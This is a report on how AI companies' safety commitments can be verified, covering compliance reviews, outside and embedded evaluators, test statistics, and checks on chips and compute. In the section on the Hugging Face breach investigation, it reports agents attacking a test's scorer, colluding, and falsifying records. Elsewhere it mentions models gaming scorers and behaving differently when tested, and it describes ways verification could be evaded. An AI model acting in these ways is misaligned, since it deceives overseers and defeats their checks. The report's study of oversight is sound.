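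The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies just after the deadline and did not count publishing something as enough to keep the promise. Its press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025), listed ten companies as having missed some part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published. Six companies received an F, and none did better than Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the same sixteen into six that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. A report could therefore defensibly state that ten companies, or only six, had kept the Seoul promise by the deadline.

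The total then barely changed. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) listed eight of the twenty signatories as having no published framework, including all three Chinese signatories at that time. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still telling Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, to publish one, and it also asked Mistral for a full framework. The deadline seemed to help before it passed, since more than half of the roughly twelve frameworks dated from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty and had little reason to hurry afterward.

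A company's safety framework can still be hard to check after it is published. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. They acknowledged that the frameworks' low scores may be natural in such a young field.

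The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, already runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of eleven voluntary commitments that the G7 governments drew up for AI developers in 2023. Companies that choose to take part answer a common set of questions about matters such as how they assess risks and secure their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not inspect them or otherwise verify their answers.

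### Letting a reviewer inside

In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review might work and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether following the framework would keep the risks acceptable. A company with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review, perhaps more easily than a company that had promised a lot.

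No single type of firm has all the skills needed for the review. The Big Four accounting firms have reviewed compliance in many industries and know how to handle confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the subject but had never done a compliance review when the proposal appeared. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour having an accounting firm lead the review, with AI specialists working under it.

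What the reviewer may look at matters even more. The proposal sorts the evidence into four types, and a promise to get outside feedback on each report about a model's capabilities shows how they differ:

- Structural evidence covers how the company says it governs itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes. The reviewer might learn which executive is responsible for getting the feedback.
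- Procedural evidence covers how the company carries out its policies, such as process documents and internal reports. The reviewer could see whether there is a procedure for choosing outside experts, and whether staff filed any comments from them.
- Operational evidence covers daily practice, such as staff interviews and message threads. The reviewer could contact the experts and find out whether they had two weeks with the report or an afternoon.
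- Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them, such as test results and logs. The reviewer could check whether the report the experts read matched what the tests had found.

A reviewer with only the structural evidence could confirm that somebody had the job, but not that anybody did it.

The reviewer also has to decide what counts as compliance. The cheapest way is to grade each sentence of the framework as written, but this leaves a lot to the reviewer's opinion. Anthropic's framework, for instance, said the company "may also solicit external expert input", which it could not violate whatever it did. A more precise way is to turn each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can check. In one hypothetical example from the proposal, the goal of keeping a safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release becomes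 five controls, including two named staff to monitor it and a quarterly review of threats.

Reviewers would test a random sample of the controls, but this is a poor way to find a single missing control, as it was with the cans of plutonium. They would do better to test every control whose failure could be catastrophic and sample the rest.

Homewood and colleagues offer three versions of a review, and a company can mix them:

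| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and a model-testing organisation | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four types |
| Test of compliance | The framework as written | A few controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
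| If the company fails | No delays | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

In the two fuller versions, customers, industry bodies and government agencies would also receive a private report. The team thinks leading companies could manage either of the lighter versions for a first review.

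The minimalist version might be useful inside a company, because a board could learn that nobody is responsible for an important task. It is close to worthless for everyone else, because the public would learn only that an accounting firm had read the organisation chart. The company could also time the review to make itself look good. The more ambitious version is the first that could give outsiders much reason for confidence, though the public would still see only the result and not the evidence for it.

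Companies can reasonably object that giving reviewers access creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that reviewers read sensitive papers in a secure room, with a log of every file they open. Staff may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a launch. Who pays the reviewer matters too, because a reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient.

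With annual reviews, people may also behave well only around the time of the visit. The proposal also considers holding a review whenever a company plans a release or has a serious incident. The public would want good behaviour just before a release, but a finding at that point could delay the product, so companies are likely to resist a review then.

### From proposals to actual audits

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews. The White House accord of September 2026 went further, with a commitment to an outside auditor or evaluator at six companies, but its text doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that two companies could comply with it through assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor". Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the minimalist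 and comprehensive columns above show that she is right.

Miles Brundage, one of Homewood's co-authors, has since founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a common scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. If auditors had to print the level on the front of their reports, companies would find it harder to pass off a quick look as a thorough one. An international body checking promises between rival governments would presumably need a level near the top of the scale.

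Outside checks that companies have already undergone tend to cover narrower questions than whether a company kept its safety promises. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Certification requires a company to satisfy an outside auditor that it manages security in an orderly way, but it doesn't cover whether the company tested a model for help with biological weapons. In October 2025, METR published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. This was outside scrutiny of a real safety claim, but METR was judging the argument rather than checking, as a compliance reviewer would, whether Anthropic had followed its own rules.

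Auditors are also starting to sell more frequent checks. Desai describes a new service from two American standards bodies that combines an ordinary security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. It could catch a safeguard that stopped working between annual visits. But it tests against the standards bodies' criteria, so it would not reveal whether a company had broken its own promises.

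### When the company changes the promise

A company can also rewrite its framework, and then a reviewer has to decide which version to use. Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

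Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious, but Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it made the pledge. A pledge to pause is valuable mostly if the company keeps it when pausing would set the company back.

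The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

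When a company has revised its commitments, the fairest approach is probably to judge each action by the text in force on the day the company took it, and to list separately every promise the company has weakened, with the date and the reason it gave. If a reviewer checked only against the new text, a company could pass by deleting whatever it was about to break. Checking only against the old text would count every revision as a breach, even one that replaced a useless test with a better one. The date matters because dropping a limit a year before any model comes near it is very different from dropping it a week after a model has crossed it.

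Frequent policy changes would complicate a review of whether a company kept its promises. METR's *Published company policies* has nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of which came out between February and May 2026. A reviewer covering June 2025 to May 2026 would have had to apply five versions.

Anthropic also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it can't keep below its threshold, and it can't revise the text of that promise alone. The promise has no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up, so a reviewer could ask whether Anthropic's 2026 policy is compatible with it. The answer is not obvious, because each company sets its own threshold and could keep the promise by raising it.

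The new condition is also harder to verify than the old pledge. To check a promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate, a reviewer needs to examine only one company's safeguards. To check whether that company has a significant lead, the reviewer also needs to know how advanced its competitors are, which they keep secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for some form of slowdown or pause. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. A reviewer inside one company could not confirm that the others had stopped.

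## Testing the models

A compliance review can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but someone has to use the model to find out what it can do. Outside evaluators have mostly done this in the last weeks before a release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting some evaluators work inside the companies for longer. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done.

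### How an evaluator runs a test

In September 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. METR wanted to find out whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It chose five tasks relevant to such research, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

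The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed if it can run programs, keep notes and try again. OpenAI calls the software that allows this a harness, and says it can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together. Two evaluators could get quite different scores for the same model on the same tasks if one spent an afternoon on the harness and the other a month. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* includes the tools, elicitation methods, resources and checks on the results in its list of things to disclose about a test.

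Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard this can be. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If evaluators with that much access can conclude only that a crossing is plausible, the threshold probably isn't yet a rule that a verifier can test.

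METR stated that, for Opus 5.5, it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment.

### "Can", "did not" and "cannot"

A test may support any of three claims about a dangerous task:

1. The model can do it.
2. The evaluators did not see the model do it.
3. The model cannot do it.

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but the evaluator has to check that the success is genuine, because models sometimes pass by tricking the scoring program. If the model never succeeds, the evaluator has shown only that it failed in these tests. But a company that promises not to release a model above some level of danger usually needs to show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing.

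Failing every test doesn't show that a model cannot do a task, partly because the failures may be due to chance. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and the evaluator makes 50 attempts. The chance of seeing no successes is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The evaluator would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In general, if a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A 1% rate matters if the model has many users, since 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes.

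A model may also fail because the evaluator hasn't found the best way to use it, and more attempts don't fix that. Three hundred failures with a poor harness are weak evidence about what the model would do with a good one. The evaluator may have had ten days to build the harness, while people who use the model after its release can take as long as they like.

Testing a model on easier tasks can sometimes give evaluators a reasonable case that it cannot do a dangerous one. If a model with good tools and plenty of attempts cannot do the simplest part of a job, it is unlikely to manage the whole job. This argument depends on a wide gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous, and the gap narrows as models improve.

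### When to trust a result

A result is most useful if the evaluator tested the same system that people will use. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran hacking tests on OpenAI models with internet access and without the filters that block hacking requests. OpenAI said the institute wanted to measure underlying ability in conditions close to a real attacker's, and stressed that the set-up did not reflect ordinary use. OpenAI had an interest in stressing this, because it was disclosing incidents during outside tests, but the distinction is real. Testing without filters helps to show what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but a company that relies on its filters to keep the risk acceptable also needs a test with them on, which helps to show what a customer could do. An evaluator who reaches the model through an API also has to trust the company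 about which model is answering, unless the evaluator can securely confirm the model's identity.

Evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It received four and narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR's ten days with Opus 5.5 were half of that. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. An evaluator in a hurry will build a worse harness and make fewer attempts, and both make a dangerous model look safer.

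Even a long test may not predict how a model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results hold outside the test setting. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents working together, so a test of one agent would probably have missed the danger. Mallen still thinks that evaluations have produced "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. That evidence covers only what researchers have seen so far, and it doesn't rule out serious harm from a model pursuing a short-term goal.

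### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators at Anthropic would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access."

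Anthropic had given much of this to one evaluator, METR, by mid-October. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

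Other evaluators at Anthropic had less access than METR. SecureBio was in the lowest of three access tiers, in which an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, but a month later it described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They differ a good deal:

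| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six staff for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
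| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and probably its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't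 be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the investigations and the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord calls for an independent evaluator but not for employee-like access, so the programme could satisfy the accord and still break the pledge.

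Apollo's terms include an unusual rule that it can publish important information from an employee interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could also keep a true warning out of the report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will similarly report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

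### What longer access adds

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR also carried out a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study addressed much the same question as the Opus 5.5 test, but used interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

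Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR said its own was higher partly because it included unreleased models. Access also helped METR discount informal Slack polls in which employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's speedup is not the whole company's.

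The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, and it will apply to almost any deep study of a leading company. The public has to rely more on an evaluator's judgment as more of the evaluator's findings come from secret data.

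A test just before release also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff use it, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the breach supports its case. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would never have covered it.

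Tests before release are still useful because an evaluator can give models from several companies the same tasks and compare the scores. Investigations are hard to compare this way because each follows different terms. The tested model is also close to the version the public will get, whereas an embedded team may spend months on one training run and miss a change made the week before launch.

### Investigating after an incident

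An investigator who arrives after an incident already knows that something went wrong and can concentrate on what happened and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is the fullest investigation of this kind so far. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate.

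The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security damage went and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

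To check that the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. Nuclear inspectors also compare one source with another, but here both sources came from OpenAI. The investigators could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

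They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had been taking a hacking test that included some impossible tasks, and the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The transcripts did not support the simpler explanation that the agents' main motive was to steal the answers.

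Other conclusions were less certain. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators could not rule out that agents had also deleted records. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The copies made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not catch the copies lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

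METR has proposed a broader inquiry, in which investigators would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It would also depend on a company agreeing to open its records just after an embarrassing failure. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

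## Checking limits on computing power and training

Evaluators can test only the models that a company gives them. If a company promises to pause training, or not to train a model above a certain size, there may be no model to test, and a verifier has to check the company's computers instead. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, usually working together for months.

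Compute is easier to count than the other main ingredients of AI development, data and algorithms. People can copy those in secret, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and cool. Very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips.

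### What a promise about compute could say

A company or state could promise to cap each training run at a set number of arithmetic operations. It could promise to register its runs by reporting each one above some size to an authority, as a 2023 US executive order temporarily required for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Or it could promise to pause some or all training for a time.

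*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the compute that a customer has used:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve during a training run. Nvidia rates its A100, an older AI chip, at 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 93 days. A verifier can count the chips and look up their peak speed, but the utilisation figure comes from the operator's records. An operator who reported 20% instead of 40% would make the run look half its real size.

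The verifier also has to know about every run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two checks, much as nuclear inspectors separate whether a declaration is correct from whether it is complete. The verifier checks that declared uses of compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

### Finding the chips

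A chip register lists AI chips with their owners and locations. A verifier compiles it from factory and sales records and compares it with what each company declares. Researchers can already do part of this from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a few hundred thousand untraced chips could be enough for a frontier training run, so these records can't yet show that nobody is training in secret.

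Cloud providers also have useful records, because they bill customers for chip use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total compute twice a year, either to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. A customer could exceed a limit undetected by splitting its use among several providers, so the providers would probably have to share information with one another.

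A verifier can also look for data centres using satellite images, which show buildings with unusually large cooling equipment, and electricity data, which can show sites that use a lot of power. This produces a list of sites and their rough sizes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch had located the sites of only 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it had limited its search to large facilities and public sources. Governments with their own satellites and spies could presumably find more.

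Small sites matter because a developer may not need to keep all its chips together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out one large training run. Satellites might miss all of these sites, so Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips from the factory onward rather than search for secret data centres.

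Inspectors can check a chip register by visiting sites to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras that show whether any chips leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Summary* of the report Scher and Thiergart wrote there says such visits could begin almost immediately with current technology. The main obstacle is getting permission to enter. Regular visits also need a large staff. The IAEA, for example, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026).

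Chips could eventually report their location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, because the signal delay limits how far a chip can be from each server. But a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a current chip and use it to fake the chip's position. Until chips are more secure, in-person inspection is more reliable.

An inspector can count the chips in a room without learning what they are doing, because a chip answering customers' questions looks the same as one training a forbidden model. Confirming that a whole site is off is much easier, since inspectors can cut the power and keep checking that it stays cut. A promise to close a data centre is therefore easier to verify than a promise to use it only for certain kinds of work.

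### Working out what the chips are doing

A chip's owner can't use software to change the reading on a power meter outside the chip. The meter measures total energy, from which a verifier can estimate how much computing took place. The estimate is poor because the same energy can run a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on A100 chips and concluded that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly. The readings become much more useful if the verifier can also re-run the declared work and measure how much energy it needs.

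The pattern of a chip's electrical current can reveal more than the total. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained a program to recognise what a chip is doing from its current. The program identified AI training with 97% accuracy on model families it had not been trained on, but it did worse against some unfamiliar attempts at disguise.

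In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one Nvidia H200 chip during permitted work and had a program flag anything different, so the program needed no examples of cheating. He then hid bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary work. The program caught all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

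This is the most encouraging of the 2026 results, but it comes from one chip and a very small model. A verifier who monitored 100,000 chips separately at the same false-alarm rate would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though the rate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out something innocent, the monitor raises constant alarms, which alert the verifier to the problem, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss later training. Kimpson did not test the method against an operator that adjusted its disguise in response to the detector.

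Network taps record the data that passes along cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes fingerprints, or hashes, of everything that passes. These are short strings that would change if anyone altered the data but do not reveal it. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, but can later pick some at random and require the company to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. The company can watch the line that carries the fingerprints to make sure nothing else leaks out.

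The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. The tap would not stop a secret training run inside the building, but it should make the finished model hard to send out through the monitored cables. Someone could still take the model out another way, so the building would also need guards.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder measure that would need no access to a company's code. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that only answer users' questions in text send out very little. The verifier could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would need only small changes to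 existing equipment, plus inspectors to check that nobody added another cable.

The chips could also keep records of their own work. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data while a program uses it and can prove which program ran. Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. That is difficult when the chip comes from a rival country, especially since nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

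### Re-running declared work

A verifier can test a company's account of a training run by repeating part of it. The company keeps its code, its training data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier picks a few intervals at random and, for each one, checks whether repeating the declared training from the first saved copy produces the next. Repeated computations don't always produce identical results, even on the same chips, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest company may be able to exploit.

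A company will not want to hand its code to a rival government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. Network taps or confidential computing would first produce fingerprints of the data each company's chips had processed. The company would later send the data to the neutral centre, which would confirm that it matched the fingerprints, run the agreed checks and release only the results. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", since each side has to believe that the other has not bugged it.

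Re-running declared work shows that it took place, and the verifier can then calculate how much computing time remains unexplained. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, with 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and verified work accounts for 6.9 million of them. The remaining 300,000 are too few for a forbidden run that takes a million chip-hours, but after four such months the unexplained time would total 1.2 million, which is enough. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total and add up the unexplained time at different sites, because a developer might combine it.

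### Asking the people who work there

A secret training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might disclose it. A whistleblower programme gives them a safe way to report a violation. Interviewers question staff separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Neither method needs new technology, and both can reveal facts that sensors can't, such as the purpose of a run or the existence of another site.

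It is hard to know how well whistleblower programmes work. Baker and colleagues think their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A small team in a country that punishes leaks severely might keep a secret for a long time. A lack of whistleblowers is therefore some evidence of compliance at a company with thousands of staff in a country with a free press, but much weaker evidence at a military laboratory.

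### Where the main studies disagree

The three large studies of these methods all found that verification is possible in principle but that most of the technology isn't ready. They differ on what to do in the meantime.

| Study | What could start soonest | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, at once | Under two years to design and test one device that fits onto existing chips; years of research for most other methods |
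| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Chip features, network taps and sensors, which parties could probably circumvent until research makes substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Satellites, intelligence and checks on staff | Perhaps several months for devices outside the chip; several years for new features inside it |

Scher and Thiergart think access can often substitute for technology. If nobody can trust a chip's location data, an inspector can go and check where the chip is. They assume that governments badly want an agreement. MIRI, which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, would probably accept more intrusive inspections than most governments would. But Scher and Thiergart's argument is a useful answer to the claim that verification must wait for better chips.

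Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of verification. One is inside the chips, two use devices outside them, and three rely on people, including national intelligence agencies. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Harack and colleagues have less faith in the layers that rely on people and would not make an agreement depend on them, though they think such checks are quick to set up and useful alongside others.

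The Oxford estimate of several months covers only designing, building and deploying a device outside the chip, which doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing. The whole scheme also needs a neutral data centre and continuous monitoring of the hardware. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They leave open how much the network version would cost at full scale.

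All three studies are about agreements between states, which could hide data centres and threaten witnesses. A company that rents its chips from a cloud provider in a democracy has fewer ways to cheat, so verifiers could probably check its promises with fewer measures. But the White House accord and the Paris Declaration don't limit compute, so their signatories have not promised to accept any of these methods.

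### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with two possible AI equivalents each, one for model development and one for compute. She considered whether each equivalent was technically possible, which institutions it would need, who would want it and how soon it could start.

Tools that rely on documents transfer best to AI. Her favourite, the public database of company news and leaks, would also take little staff time, since the IAEA's analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on theirs. The agency also lets countries volunteer more information than they are required to give, such as extra trade records, and report monthly instead of once a year. AI companies could volunteer incident reports and the detailed results of red-teaming. Counting items also transfers in principle, and chips are easier to count than plutonium in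 a tank, but no authority can yet demand a list of them.

Among arms control verification tools, those that measure nuclear material transfer least well to AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no equivalent. It adds that an inspector can measure uranium without being as capable as the people who enriched it, whereas judging what an advanced model can do may require comparable ability.

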